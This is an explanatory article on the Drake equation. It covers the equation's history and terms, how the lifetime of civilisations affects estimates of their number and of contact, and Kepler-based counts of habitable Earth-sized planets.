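# How Common Is Intelligent Life? Base Rates in the Drake Equation and Their Dependence on the Survival of Civilisations

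## The Drake equation and its seven terms

The Drake equation is a formula for estimating how many civilisations in our Galaxy, the Milky Way, are producing signs of technology that others could detect. The American radio astronomer Frank Drake wrote it in 1961. Nobody can count such civilisations directly, so the equation splits the problem into seven smaller ones and multiplies the answers:

N = R∗ × f_p × n_e × f_l × f_i × f_c × L

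N is the expected number of detectable civilisations in the Galaxy at one time. The terms on the right are:

- R∗, the number of suitable stars that form in the Galaxy each year;
- f_p, the fraction of those stars that have planets;
- n_e, the average number of habitable planets around each star that has planets;
- f_l, the fraction of habitable planets on which life begins;
- f_i, the fraction of living planets on which intelligence evolves;
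- f_c, the fraction of planets with intelligent life that go on to produce detectable technology;
- L, the average time, in years, for which a civilisation stays detectable.

L is the length of time a civilisation remains detectable, though it is easy to misread as the lifespan of a species. Haqq-Misra and Kopparapu (2017), in *The Drake Equation as a Function of Spectral Type and Time*, point out that a civilisation could live on long after some new technology had made it undetectable.

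### The Green Bank meeting

In the spring of 1960 Drake carried out the first radio search for other civilisations, using a 26-metre dish at the National Radio Astronomy Observatory in Green Bank, West Virginia. He pointed it at two nearby Sun-like stars and found nothing. The next summer J. Peter Pearman of the National Academy of Sciences rang him to propose a meeting on whether more searches were worthwhile. Drake (2010) recalls that the two of them listed every scientist they knew who was thinking about the subject and got to ten, including themselves.

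Drake had to set the agenda. He listed what one would need to know to find life in space and tried to rank the topics by importance, but they all seemed equally important. Then he noticed that multiplying them together gave the number of civilisations there were to find. He wrote the result on a blackboard on 1 November 1961. He was later surprised at the equation's fame, since "it didn't take any deep intellectual effort or insight on my part".

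It is less clear than textbooks suggest which values the participants agreed on. The SETI Institute, a Californian organisation that searches for extraterrestrial intelligence, says that the conference produced no official estimates. Reference works still usually give one set of ranges for it, and the first two columns of the table show the low and high ends of those ranges. The third column shows the values Drake gave an interviewer in 2011, in *The Drake Equation Turns 50*. The fourth shows the values attributed to him by *The Drake Equation* (Scoles and Heatherly, 2011), a classroom guide by two of the observatory's staff.

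| Term | Usual figures, low | Usual figures, high | 2011 interview | Classroom guide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R∗ (stars per year) | 1 | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| f_p | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| n_e | 1 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| f_l | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| f_i | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.01 |
| f_c | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.01 |
| First six multiplied (per year) | 0.02 | 0.5 | 24 | 0.001 |
| L (years) | 1,000 | 100 million | 10,000 | 10,000 |
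| N | 20 | 50 million | 240,000 | 10 |

At the low end of the usual figures, 1 × 0.2 × 1 × 1 × 1 × 0.1 gives 0.02 new civilisations a year, or one every fifty years. If each lasts 1,000 years, the Galaxy holds 20 at a time. At the high end, 1 × 0.5 × 5 × 1 × 1 × 0.2 gives 0.5 a year, or one every two years. If each lasts 100 million years, the Galaxy holds 50 million at a time.

Drake remembered the first six factors as multiplying to "roughly the value of 1", so that N was about equal to L. None of the columns gives 1, though the high end of the usual figures is within a factor of two of it. The product is close to 1 because the participants took life and intelligence to be certain on any habitable planet, which sets two of the terms to 1. Of the other four, two are one or more (stars per year and planets per star) and two are fractions, so they partly cancel. The match also depends on measuring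 time in years, since a rate of one civilisation per year is 100 per century.

The table also shows why survival seemed to matter so much. N is 2.5 million times larger at the high end of the usual figures than at the low end. L accounts for a factor of 100,000, and the other six terms together account for a factor of 25. But f_l and f_i add nothing to the spread because both ends set them to exactly 1, even though nobody at Green Bank had any measurements of either.

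The argument at the meeting was largely about L, the average time a civilisation remains detectable. *The alien life summit* (Billings, 2013) describes how the physicist Philip Morrison, who had worked on the atomic bomb, worried that societies might become visible to the Galaxy at about the time they became able to destroy themselves. If they lasted only a decade on average, Morrison estimated, there would probably be just one at any time. Carl Sagan, then a 27-year-old astronomer, replied that some might achieve stability and last as long as their stars. Drake guessed 10,000 years. The observatory's director, Otto Struve, closed the meeting with a toast to L, hoping it would turn out to be very large.

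### Birth rate times lifetime

The first six terms multiplied together give the number of detectable civilisations that arise in the Galaxy each year. This is the birth rate, Γ, so the equation becomes N = ΓL. Kipping and Lewis (2024), in *Do SETI Optimists Have a Fine-Tuning Problem?*, favour this short form because it answers several old criticisms. Critics have wanted extra factors for multicellular life, or for intelligence that arises on moons, but these would only raise or lower Γ.

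If 30 customers enter a shop every hour and each stays ten minutes, there are on average five inside, because those inside at any moment arrived during the last ten minutes. Balbi (2017), in *The Impact of the Temporal Distribution of Communicating Civilizations on their Detectability*, notes that the Drake equation applies this rule, which queueing theorists call Little's law. The derivation in *Demography of galactic technosignatures* (2020) uses the same reasoning. A civilisation of longevity L is still transmitting today only if it began within the last L years, so one counts the civilisations that began in that window.

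The rule applies only in a steady state, which here means that customers have arrived at a roughly constant rate for at least the length of a visit. If a shop opened two minutes ago and has one customer in it, multiplying the arrival rate by the length of a visit would wrongly give five.

Kipping (2021), in *A Stationary Drake Equation Distribution as a Balance of Birth-Death Processes*, thinks the Galaxy is in a steady state, at least over the last 100 million years or so, because the Galaxy as a whole hardly changes in that time. Balbi thinks nothing justifies this assumption. In his example, a million civilisations have arisen within 1,000 light-years of Earth over the Galaxy's history. According to the Drake equation, they must last about 10,000 years on average for one to be detectable now. In his simulations, the required average ranges from 1,000 to 100 million years, depending on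 when most of the civilisations appeared. The astronomer Milan Ćirković makes the related objection, in *The Temporal Aspect of the Drake Equation and SETI*, that the Galaxy has not formed stars at a uniform rate.

Much of this dispute disappears if Γ means the birth rate in the recent past instead of an average over all of galactic history. If L is 10,000 years, the birth rate has to hold steady for only that long, which seems a safe assumption. But if some civilisations last for billions of years, ΓL overstates how many there are so far, because they are still accumulating. Kipping and Lewis add that ΓL has no upper limit, so a large enough L would give more civilisations than stars. Their own version caps the number of civilisations at the number of places available.

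### Why a base rate is hard to form

A base rate is how often something happens in a set of comparable cases, called the reference class. Astronomers can get a base rate for f_p by counting. Scoles and Heatherly give the example of a survey of 100,000 stars that finds planets around 40,000, which makes f_p 0.4. A base rate usually serves as a prior, the probability one assigns before looking at the evidence in a particular case. The posterior is the probability after looking at that evidence. By Bayes' theorem, the posterior odds between two hypotheses are the prior odds times the Bayes factor, which is how many times more probable the evidence is under one hypothesis than under the other.

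Astronomers cannot estimate the last four terms by counting cases, because Earth is the only planet known to have life. Frank and Sullivan (2013), in *Sustainability and the Astrobiological Perspective*, call this astrobiology's "N=1 dilemma", where N is the sample size.

A sample of one would still be informative if it were drawn at random. Kipping and Lewis borrow an illustration from the physicist Edwin Jaynes, who imagined adding an unknown compound to a row of beakers of water. The compound will probably dissolve in nearly all of the beakers or in hardly any, so the experimenter can learn a great deal from a single trial. Humans, however, could only ever have found themselves in a beaker where the compound dissolved, so their sample is not random. This bias is called an observer selection effect.

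Suppose one hypothesis is that life starts on almost every habitable planet and the other is that it starts on one in a trillion. Observers would find life on their own planet under either hypothesis, so finding it has a Bayes factor of 1 and doesn't change the odds. Kipping and Lewis conclude that the bare fact of human existence is useless as evidence here.

They accept some inferences from the Solar System but not others. Someone might correctly guess from Neptune and Uranus that planets of their size are common, because Neptune had little effect on whether observers would exist. Someone who knew only Earth might also guess, wrongly, that planets typically have liquid water on the surface. Life depends on that water, so observers see it on their own planet however rare it is.

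Drake defended his equation against the charge of speculation by saying that everything in it has happened at least once. This is true, and it means that none of the factors is zero, but f_l could still be 1 or one in a trillion. Gertz (2021) goes further in *The Drake Equation at 60* and concludes that the equation cannot be solved for N.

### What N does and does not measure

Whether another civilisation has ever arisen in the Galaxy depends on the number of habitable planets and the chance that any one of them produces a civilisation, but not on L. According to a calculation by Frank and Sullivan, reported by NASA, another technological species has probably evolved in the Milky Way at some time if the chance per habitable planet is better than one in 60 billion.

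At the classroom guide's birth rate of 0.001 a year, ten million civilisations would arise in ten billion years. If each stayed detectable for 10,000 years, ten would be detectable today. Kipping observes that extinct civilisations should far outnumber surviving ones whenever L is much shorter than the period over which civilisations have been arising, and that this is a reason to search for artefacts as well as signals.

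Even if N is large, other civilisations may be hard to detect. Drake calculated that if 10,000 civilisations are transmitting among some 100 billion stars, astronomers need to search about ten million stars to expect to find one. He also said that receivers good enough to pick up alien mobile phones could detect practically every civilisation, whereas receivers that catch only the most powerful transmitters would find very few. N also does not account for the travel time of signals, which can take up to about 100,000 years to cross the Galaxy, so a civilisation may be extinct by the time its signal arrives.

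N is an average, and this trips people up. An estimate of N = 1 does not mean that there is exactly one civilisation. Glade, Ballet and Bastien (2011), in *A Stochastic Process Approach of the Drake Equation Parameters*, treated births as a Poisson process, in which events happen independently and at a steady average rate, like calls reaching a telephone exchange. They proved that the number of civilisations alive at one time then settles into a Poisson distribution with mean ΓL. The probability of finding exactly k of them is N^k × e^(−N) / k!, and setting k to zero gives the chance that there are none:

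P(nobody) = e^(−N)

If the expected number of civilisations in the Galaxy, N, is 1, the chance that there are none is 37 per cent. Glade and colleagues use the classroom guide's birth rate, and with a lifetime of 200 years they get N = 0.2, for which the chance of none is 82 per cent. With a lifetime of 10,000 years, N is 10, give or take about three, and the chance of none falls to roughly one in 22,000.

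Humans already exist, but if civilisations arise independently of one another, e^(−N) is still the chance that there is nobody else, and another civilisation is more likely than not to exist once N passes 0.69. Kipping instead excludes hypothetical galaxies with no civilisations, since nobody could be in one, and calculates the fraction of the rest that contain at least two. That fraction passes one half at N = 1.26. The difference between the two thresholds is tiny compared with the uncertainty in N itself. The formula e^(−N) assumes that N is known, so anyone unsure of N has to average it over all the values they think possible.

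### Optimists and pessimists

*A Numerical Testbed for Hypotheses of Extraterrestrial Life and Intelligence* (2008) uses the labels "contact optimists" and "contact pessimists" for the two camps that formed around the equation. Their estimates of N range from 0.00001 to a million.

Optimists hold that N is about L, as Drake did until his death. In 2011 he put f_l at 1 because chemists had found so many routes to the molecules of life and because life appeared on Earth about as early as it could have. He put f_i at 1 because the fossil record shows brains getting bigger, and f_c at 1 because he thought toolmaking leads to more advanced technology. His values for the terms other than L multiply to 24, but he rounded the equation to N = L and usually gave 10,000 for both. Sagan's estimate in the 1960s was higher, at about a million, according to CUNY's textbook chapter *The Drake Equation and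 the Fermi Paradox*.

Pessimists think N is about 1 or far below it, either because L is small or because Γ is tiny. Morrison feared that L is small because civilisations arise often enough but then destroy themselves. Others suspect a tiny Γ. Only one of the billions of species that have lived on Earth built radio telescopes, which some people take as a sign that f_i is minute, and f_l could be minute as well. Kipping and Lewis think the beaker argument applies to both terms. Life should start either nearly everywhere that conditions are right or almost nowhere, because a fraction in between would need finely balanced conditions. If so, it is not surprising that the camps disagree so widely.

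The two routes to pessimism have very different implications for how much survival matters. If Γ is one civilisation per trillion years, N is only 0.001 even if each civilisation lasts a billion years, and the chance that humans are alone in the Galaxy is 99.9 per cent. If Γ is one per year, a lifetime of only ten years gives N = 10. L can plausibly lie anywhere between about a century and the age of the Galaxy, about ten billion years. Survival therefore determines whether other civilisations exist only if Γ is between about one per century and one per ten billion years. At higher rates, others probably exist even if civilisations are short-lived, and at lower rates there are probably none, however long they last.

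## How the survival of civilisations enters the estimate

The Drake equation multiplies its terms together, so doubling any one of them doubles N, whether it is L, the rate of star formation or the fraction of habitable planets on which life begins. The claim that survival dominates the result can therefore only mean that L has the widest range of plausible values.

L, the length of time a civilisation stays detectable, could be anything from a century to the age of the Galaxy. That range spans a factor of 100 million, so L is far less certain than the rate of star formation. But f_l, the fraction of habitable planets on which life begins, can be more uncertain still, because it has no lower limit above zero. Someone who thinks f_l could be anywhere from one in a trillion to one has a range that spans a factor of a trillion.

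### Two groups of civilisations

L is an average over civilisations that may meet very different fates. Suppose that a fraction s of them get through an early dangerous period and then last for L_long years, while the rest last for only L_short years. If s is 1 per cent, then out of every 1,000 civilisations 10 are long-lived and 990 are short-lived. Adding up all their years and dividing by 1,000 gives the average. In general:

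L = (1 − s) × L_short + s × L_long

The table gives N for short-lived civilisations that last 1,000 years and long-lived ones that last a billion. Each N is L multiplied by one of three birth rates.

| Fraction that survive (s) | Average lifetime (L), years | N if Γ is 0.1 a year | N if Γ is one per 100,000 years | N if Γ is one per billion years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 100 | 0.01 | 0.000001 |
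| One in a million | 2,000 | 200 | 0.02 | 0.000002 |
| 1% | 10 million | 1 million | 100 | 0.01 |
| 10% | 100 million | 10 million | 1,000 | 0.1 |

If one civilisation in a million survives for a billion years, it adds as many years as all the others combined, so L doubles. When the surviving fraction s is much larger than that, L is very nearly s × L_long. At 1 per cent, the short-lived civilisations contribute only 990 years to an average of ten million, and that average would barely change if they lasted a century or ten thousand years instead of a thousand.

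At a birth rate of 0.1 a year, the Galaxy holds 100 civilisations even if none of them survives the dangerous period, so survival affects how many there are but not whether there are any. At one birth per billion years, N stays below 1 in every row, and the chance that there are none is 90 per cent even if a tenth of civilisations survive. At one birth per 100,000 years, survival determines whether there are likely to be any. The chance of an empty Galaxy is 99 per cent if none survives and practically zero if 1 per cent survive.

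The figure of 1 per cent comes from Carl Sagan. He and the Soviet astronomer Iosif Shklovskii used it in their book *Intelligent Life in the Universe* (1966), and Sagan repeated the reasoning in the opening chapter of *Interstellar Communication*, edited by Ponnamperuma and Cameron (1974). He assumed ten new stars a year, an f_c of 1 per cent and a value of 1 for every other term before L, which gives N = 0.1 L.

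Sagan then worked through two cases. In the pessimistic one, civilisations destroy themselves about ten years after they become able to communicate, so N is 1 and ours is the only one. In the optimistic one, 1 per cent of civilisations learn to handle their social and political problems and last about a billion years. The average lifetime is then ten million years and N is a million, a figure he had already reached in his 1963 paper *Direct contact among galactic civilizations by relativistic interstellar spaceflight*. The nearest neighbours would be a few hundred light-years away.

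Sagan admitted that this was speculation, and he had no evidence for the 1 per cent. He thought the answer depended almost entirely on L, the term he knew least about, but that is true only with his other values. He set f_l to 1 because chemists can quickly make the building blocks of life in the laboratory, though he conceded that this is not the same as making life. If f_l were one in a billion instead, 1 per cent survival would give an N of 0.001.

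In 2004 the astrobiologist David Grinspoon took the idea further, suggesting that some civilisations overcome every threat to their existence and become "immortals". Haqq-Misra and Kopparapu report his version as L = f_IC × T, where f_IC is the fraction of civilisations that become immortal and T is the time over which this has been happening. This is the two-group formula without the short-lived civilisations, and with the age of the process in place of L_long. If one civilisation in a thousand became immortal and the process began five billion years ago, L would be five million years. Nobody knows how to measure f_IC, so the proposal replaces one unknown with another, though it does show that the fraction of immortals is the unknown that matters.

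### What survival cannot make up for

N can't be larger than the number of civilisations that have ever arisen, which at a steady birth rate is about Γ × ten billion years. If Γ is below one per ten billion years, N is below 1 even if every civilisation has survived.

The practical limit is tighter because the longest lifetime in the two-group example is a billion years. N therefore reaches 1 only if the fraction of civilisations that survive is at least 1/(Γ × one billion years). That fraction is 1 per cent at one birth per ten million years and 100 per cent at one birth per billion years.

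Stars also limit how long civilisations can last. Haqq-Misra and Kopparapu argue that a civilisation that stays on its home planet can't outlast the planet's habitable period. If intelligence takes about four billion years to evolve everywhere, as it did on Earth, a civilisation around a Sun-like star has at most six billion years left. One around a slightly heavier F-type star, which burns for only about four billion years, would have no time left. Smaller stars last longer than the Galaxy has existed, so the limit for civilisations around them is the Galaxy's age. A civilisation that could move to another planet or star would not be limited by its home planet's habitable period.

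A high birth rate can likewise raise N only so far. In *A probabilistic analysis of the Fermi paradox in terms of the Drake formula*, Prantzos (2020) estimates that the Galaxy forms about 0.1 habitable planets a year. Even if every one of them produced a civilisation, N could be no more than 0.1 L. His estimate excludes planets around red dwarfs, the smallest and most common stars. Including them would raise it by a factor of 10 to 20.

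Prantzos's figure implies that if civilisations last 1,000 years on average, the Galaxy has at most 100 of them, no matter how readily life and intelligence arise. For there to be a million, their average lifetime would have to be at least ten million years. Long survival is therefore necessary for a crowded Galaxy, but it doesn't guarantee even one other civilisation.

Prantzos interprets a value of N below 1 as the fraction of time for which the Galaxy is occupied, so such a value is compatible with at least one civilisation existing now. In his example, four civilisations arise over 40 million years and each lasts two million, so the Galaxy is occupied for eight million years and N is 0.2. Each civilisation has the Galaxy to itself, with long gaps before and after, and may never learn of the others. This interpretation is accurate when N is small, but as N approaches 1, lifetimes start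 to overlap and the occupied fraction falls below N.

### The mean and the median

Real lifetimes would presumably not fall into two groups. Suppose instead that they follow a log-uniform distribution from 100 years to ten billion years, so that as many civilisations last between 100 and 1,000 years as between one billion and ten billion. The range covers eight factors of ten, and half of all civilisations fall in the lowest four, so the median lifetime is a million years.

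The mean is much larger. For a log-uniform distribution, it is the difference between the largest and smallest values divided by the natural logarithm of their ratio. Here that is ten billion years divided by 18.4, or about 540 million years. The one civilisation in eight that lasts more than a billion years accounts for 90 per cent of the mean, and the shorter-lived half accounts for about 0.01 per cent.

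L in the Drake equation is the mean lifetime of civilisations, so a few that last for a very long time could make it large even if most die young. To show that L is small, one would need to know that hardly any civilisations, perhaps fewer than one in a million, last that long. A handful of known cases could never establish this, which is also a problem for estimating L from the lifetimes of past societies.

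The estimate depends heavily on what the log-uniform distribution describes. If it describes how lifetimes vary from one civilisation to another, then at one birth per 100,000 years N would be about 5,400 and the Galaxy would almost certainly be inhabited. If it describes an observer's uncertainty about a single number, the average lifetime L of all civilisations, the average N would still be 5,400, but there would be a 34 per cent chance that nobody else is out there, because L might well be less than 100,000 years. People often confuse these two readings. Someone who says "L could be anything from a century to ten billion years" is usually expressing uncertainty, and should not go on to treat 540 million years as an established average.

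### Why any civilisation that astronomers detect is probably old

Civilisations that last a long time are also over-represented among those that exist at any moment. In the table's 1 per cent row, with a birth rate of 0.1 a year, 99 per cent of new civilisations are short-lived, but only about 100 of the million existing at any one time are.

Balbi and Ćirković (2021), in *Longevity is the key factor in the search for technosignatures*, apply this to searches for technosignatures, which are signs of technology detectable from a distance. They write the number of technosignatures as N = N_tot × L/T_G, where N_tot is the number that have ever appeared and T_G is the Galaxy's age. Light takes at most about 100,000 years to reach Earth from anywhere in the Galaxy, so the light from any technosignature that ended earlier than that has already passed us. A technosignature that began a billion years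 ago must therefore have lasted nearly a billion years to be visible now.

One simulation placed a million technosignatures within 1,000 light-years of Earth, with start dates spread evenly over ten billion years and log-uniform durations of up to a billion years. Nearly all of those that could be seen today had lasted for a million years or more. Moving the start dates closer to the present, or replacing the log-uniform distribution with one uniform in years, hardly changed the result. With start dates based on the ages of Earth-like planets, the median age of a detectable technosignature was over 100 million years.

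They also calculated how many technosignatures must have appeared in that region for one to be detectable now, if start dates are spread evenly:

- ten million, if each lasts 1,000 years;
- 10,000, if each lasts a million years;
- ten, if each lasts a billion years.

Ten million is roughly the number of stars in the region, so short-lived technosignatures would have to appear around nearly every star, but a few exceptionally long-lived ones would be enough. Balbi and Ćirković think a large average L sounds less plausible than it should because people imagine that it requires most civilisations to be long-lived.

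In one of their models, the hazard rate (the chance per year that a civilisation ends) rises for the first 1,000 years, stays level until 10,000 years and then falls with age. The fall follows Lindy's law, under which things that have already lasted a long time tend to last longer still. The median lifetime is about 800 years, but about 1 per cent of civilisations last more than a million. The number of technosignatures needed is then about 30,000, compared with six million if every one lasted 1,000 years and start dates followed the same pattern. They offer the model as an illustration, not a forecast. Its optimistic result depends entirely on the assumption that the risk falls after 10,000 years, for which there is no direct evidence.

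The simulations show what a detectable technosignature would probably be like, but not that any exist. Both distributions that Balbi and Ćirković tried contain many technosignatures that last more than a million years, and they accept that in reality there may be none that last that long.

They also distinguish how long a technosignature lasts from how long its makers survive. The Voyager probes could drift through space long after humans are gone, and a short-lived civilisation could leave a beacon that works for a billion years. L can therefore be large even if no one survives, as long as N counts relics as well as living civilisations.

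The same separation arises for ordinary radio signals. Grimaldi, Marcy, Drake and colleagues (2018) showed in *Area Coverage of Expanding E.T. Signals in the Galaxy* that the average number of different transmissions now reaching Earth equals N, the number of civilisations now transmitting. But if L is below 100,000 years, the transmissions may not come from those civilisations, because the signals take so long to arrive.

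### Contact depends on more than N

N depends on L no more strongly than on the other factors, but the chance of contact depends more strongly on L. Prantzos assumes that each civilisation explores outwards at a constant speed for as long as it lasts. If L doubles, the radius each one explores doubles and the volume grows eightfold. There are also twice as many civilisations at any time, so together they cover sixteen times as much space. Once a region is wider than the Galaxy's disc is thick, it can grow only along the disc, and doubling L multiplies the total by eight. In either case, doubling f_l would only double the total.

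This is a second and better-founded sense in which L dominates, but it concerns meetings between civilisations rather than their existence. It also holds only if civilisations expand outward steadily. Prantzos notes that if explorers wander at random instead, the volume each civilisation covers grows only as L to the power 1.5.

Tsumura (2026) applies similar reasoning to signals in *The contact frontier in Galactic civilization networks*, defining contactability as the expected number of civilisations within the distance that light travels during one civilisation's lifetime, L. Contactability grows as the cube of L. With an optimistic birth rate of 0.015 civilisations a year, it reaches 1 when civilisations last about 5,500 years and the Galaxy holds about 83 of them.

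The cube law holds only if a civilisation's signals can be detected as far away as they have had time to travel. In *Spacetime Contactability in Galactic Civilization Networks* (2026), Tsumura drops that assumption, since the power of transmitters and receivers also limits the range. He cites estimates that SKA1-Mid, a large radio telescope, could detect leakage from mobile phone networks like Earth's from about four light-years away and a planetary radar beam from about 12,000. If equipment sets the range, contactability is proportional to L, as N is.

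Prantzos and the earlier papers by Tsumura mostly treat all civilisations as having the same lifetime. Prantzos thinks the mean of L matters more than the shape of its distribution, though both are unknown. He is right about N, because the number of civilisations alive at one time follows a Poisson distribution with mean ΓL, whatever the spread of lifetimes. A Galaxy where every civilisation lasts ten million years has the same N, and the same chance of being empty, as one where 1 per cent last a billion years and the rest die almost at once.

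Tsumura's *Lifetime Distributions in Galactic Civilization Networks* (December 2026) works out when the mean lifetime is no longer enough to describe a population of civilisations. He gave each simulated civilisation its own lifetime, drawn from a skewed distribution with a standard deviation equal to its mean. In one population, where every civilisation had the same detection range, a typical civilisation could detect as many others as it could if all lifetimes were equal, and relayed messages spread about as far.

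In the other population, longer-lived civilisations also had proportionally longer ranges, though the average area covered was the same. The number detectable at one time rose 3.1-fold, and the density needed for civilisations to link into a large network fell by about 80 per cent. In a model of the Galaxy's disc, the zone where relayed messages reach at least half of the other civilisations extended about 13,000 light-years further out. Long-lived civilisations contribute more here both because they transmit for longer and because their signals reach further. Whether longevity and range go together is unknown. A civilisation that lasts a million years might build stronger transmitters, or it might stop leaking radio waves.

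### Repeated emergence and spread to other stars

The aerospace engineer Robert Zubrin argues in *Mistakes in the Drake Equation* (2018) that the equation itself is wrong, because it allows each planet only one civilisation and ignores the possibility that civilisations settle other stars. The assumption of one civilisation per planet is still common. *Constraining the Lifespan of Intelligent Technological Civilization in the Galaxy* (2026), for example, adopts it explicitly.

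Zubrin argues that humans would rebuild global civilisation within 1,000 years of a nuclear war, unless the war killed everyone. If an asteroid wiped out humans and most other land animals, he thinks evolution would need perhaps 20 million years to produce another technological species, because 30 million years ago the ancestors of humans were no cleverer than otters. He estimates that the Galaxy has two billion planets with mature biospheres. If each produces a new civilisation every 20 million years, 100 appear across the Galaxy each year, and with an average lifetime of 50,000 years N is five million. The ordinary Drake equation, with the same lifetime and the other values he chose, gives 400.

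Most of the gap comes from repetition. If each of his two billion planets produced one civilisation in ten billion years, the same method would give an N of 10,000, so repetition multiplies the answer by 500. Repetition raises the birth rate, Γ, but the equation is still N = ΓL. The objection therefore shows only that counting one civilisation per planet may underestimate Γ.

An average wait of 20 million years is also hard to believe. Animals with backbones have lived on land for well over 300 million years, and as far as anyone knows they have produced a technological species once. If the wait were usually 20 million years, they should have produced about fifteen. Rebuilding after a collapse is much more plausible than evolving a new species, because the people and some of their knowledge survive.

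A rebuilt civilisation can count either as a new birth or as a continuation of the old one. If a planet has five episodes of technology that last 1,000 years each, one can either multiply Γ by five or set L to 5,000 years. Either choice gives the same N, but making both changes would count the episodes twice. *Projections of Earth's Technosphere* (2026) treats rebuilding as a continuation and uses a duty cycle, the fraction of the time for which a civilisation's technology is active. A civilisation that is active for 30 per cent of a million years would be detectable for 300,000 years in total. Two such civilisations would both be active only 9 per cent of the time, so a Galaxy with many of them could still seem quiet.

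Spread to other stars is a more serious difficulty. Grimaldi and colleagues assume that Γ does not depend on L, but they note that this fails if civilisations colonise other systems or set up independent transmitters there. Longer-lived civilisations would then give rise to more new ones, which N = ΓL does not account for.

Zubrin estimates how the lifetime of a civilisation, L, affects the number of settled systems in the Galaxy. He assumes that a settled region expands at an average of 0.25 per cent of the speed of light and that its inhabitants occupy a tenth of the stars inside it. He gets 2.4 million settled systems if L is 10,000 years, 1.5 billion if it is 50,000 years, and 40 billion, which is every suitable star, if it is 200,000 years. This twentyfold increase in L multiplies the number of settled systems by about 17,000, and Zubrin concludes that L "completely dominates" the picture.

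If civilisations almost never begin, the Galaxy is probably empty, however widely any that do arise would spread. Suppose Γ, the rate at which civilisations arise, is one per trillion years. The chance that any has arisen in ten billion years is then about 1 per cent. If such a civilisation settled a billion stars and kept them, the average number of inhabited systems would be ten million, yet 99 times out of 100 there would be none. The rule that the chance of an empty Galaxy is e^(−N) fails here because settled systems do not arise independently of one another. The rule should instead use the expected number of independent origins, which survival does not affect.

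## Counts of stars and habitable planets

Astronomers can estimate only the first three terms of the Drake equation by counting. Most of their evidence on small planets comes from transits, the slight dimming of a star when a planet passes in front of it. Between 2009 and 2013, NASA's Kepler space telescope watched more than 150,000 stars, most of them broadly similar to the Sun, for transits. Its main purpose was to find the average number of rocky planets per star in the habitable zone, the range of distances at which a planet with an atmosphere like Earth's could have liquid water on its surface. Astronomers call this average eta-Earth.

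Eta-Earth is the average number of rocky habitable-zone planets per star, with or without planets, while n_e is the average number of habitable planets per star that has planets. If every rocky planet in the habitable zone is habitable, eta-Earth equals f_p × n_e and can replace both terms in the Drake equation. That assumption is generous. Fernandes, Johnson and colleagues (2025), in *Are We There Yet?*, stress that habitability may also depend on a planet's water, magnetic field and plate tectonics, none of which Kepler could measure.

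### Turning transits into a rate

A distant observer would see Earth dim the Sun by less than one part in 10,000, for at most 13 hours a year. Surveys miss most planets like this, so astronomers must estimate how many unseen planets each detection represents.

Most planets never pass in front of their star as seen from Earth. For a circular orbit tilted at random, the chance that the planet does so is roughly the star's radius divided by the planet's distance from it. For Earth and the Sun that is 1 in 215, so each planet found this way in an Earth-like orbit around a Sun-like star represents about 215 such planets.

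Software also misses some of the planets that do cross in front of their stars. The Kepler team measured this loss by adding artificial transits to the real data, running the usual search and counting how many it recovered (Bryson, Kunimoto and colleagues, 2025, *Why Estimating η⊕ is Difficult*). If the search recovers a tenth of them, each real detection counts ten times.

Correcting for false alarms lowers the estimate. Kepler orbited the Sun every 372.5 days, and its electronics were sensitive to temperature, so its data contained spurious dips that repeated about once a year, as those of a planet like Earth would. To estimate how many false alarms remained, the team inverted the brightness data, which hides real planets but keeps many of the spurious signals, and also shuffled the order of the observing seasons. In one analysis, the correction cut eta-Earth from 0.30 to 0.13.

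Suppose a survey of 100,000 stars finds ten candidate Earths, half of them false alarms, and the software detects a tenth of the planets that transit. Only about one such planet in 215 has an orbit aligned so that we see it transit, so the estimate is 5 × 10 × 215 = 10,750 planets, or 0.11 per star. Each candidate adds about 1,000 planets to the estimate. Real studies fit a statistical model instead, but they make the same corrections.

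### Why Kepler's data need extending

The Kepler team required three transits before they counted a planet. The data span 1,420 days, so no planet with a year longer than 710 days could qualify. On a cautious definition, the habitable zone of a typical star in the sample runs from 363 to 811 days, so a planet with Earth's 365-day year would be just inside the inner edge. The tests with artificial transits covered only orbits of up to 500 days. Kepler found hardly any planets smaller than 1.25 times Earth's radius in the zone.

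Kepler's measurements were noisier than planned because most Sun-like stars turned out to vary more in brightness than the Sun, which its designers had assumed was typical. Four more years of observing would have made up for the extra noise, but the survey ended in 2013 when a second of the four wheels that kept the telescope pointing steadily failed.

Astronomers therefore fit a curve to the planets Kepler found easily, which are larger or closer to their stars, and extend it to Earth-sized planets in year-long orbits. Bergsten, Ciardi and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling the Impact of Unresolved Stellar Companions on Detection Sensitivity*, fit a curve to 2,062 planets with orbits of 2 to 100 days and extend it to orbits of 811 days.

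The curve may have the wrong shape because many small planets in tight orbits may be the cores of larger planets that lost their atmospheres to the star's heat. Planets further out would not have lost their atmospheres this way. One group left out these possible cores and got an eta-Earth four to eight times lower. The far end of the curve also depends on very few detections. When Bryson and colleagues removed one planet from the edge of the data, eta-Earth halved, and when they removed two, it fell to a third of its original value.

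### Current estimates

Published values span two orders of magnitude. The table gives recent ones for Sun-like stars. The "wide" habitable zone extends both closer to the star and further out because it is based on the assumption that Venus and Mars were once habitable. The figures from Bryson and colleagues are the Kepler team's final results, published in 2021. They come in pairs because the team tried two extreme assumptions about orbits longer than 500 days.

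| Source | Planet radius (Earth = 1) | Planets per star | Range including errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bryson and colleagues, cautious zone | 0.5–1.5 | 0.37–0.60 | 0.16–1.50 |
| Bryson and colleagues, wide zone | 0.5–1.5 | 0.58–0.88 | 0.25–2.16 |
| Bergsten and colleagues, cautious zone | 0.7–1.5 | 0.10–0.12 | 0.06–0.16 |
| Bergsten and colleagues, wide zone | 0.7–1.5 | 0.16–0.19 | 0.10–0.25 |

Bergsten and colleagues corrected for unseen companion stars, which earlier studies had mostly ignored. When two stars look like one, the second star's light makes a transit look shallower, so a small planet is easier to miss. The team took sharper images of 198 Kepler stars and found unnoticed companions to 20 per cent of them. Correcting for these companions raised eta-Earth in the conservative habitable zone from 0.08 to 0.10. If 45 per cent of the stars have companions, the rate among nearby stars,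 the estimate rises to 0.12.

Two other studies agree better with Bergsten's figures than with the Kepler team's. *ExoMOD I* (2026) gives 0.17 for planets of 0.5 to 2 Earth radii, and 0.15 or 0.18 with other versions of its model. *Exoplanet Orbital Distribution around FGK Sun-like Host Stars I* (2026) gives about 0.1 for rocky planets somewhat larger than Earth, if the pattern in closer orbits continues outwards.

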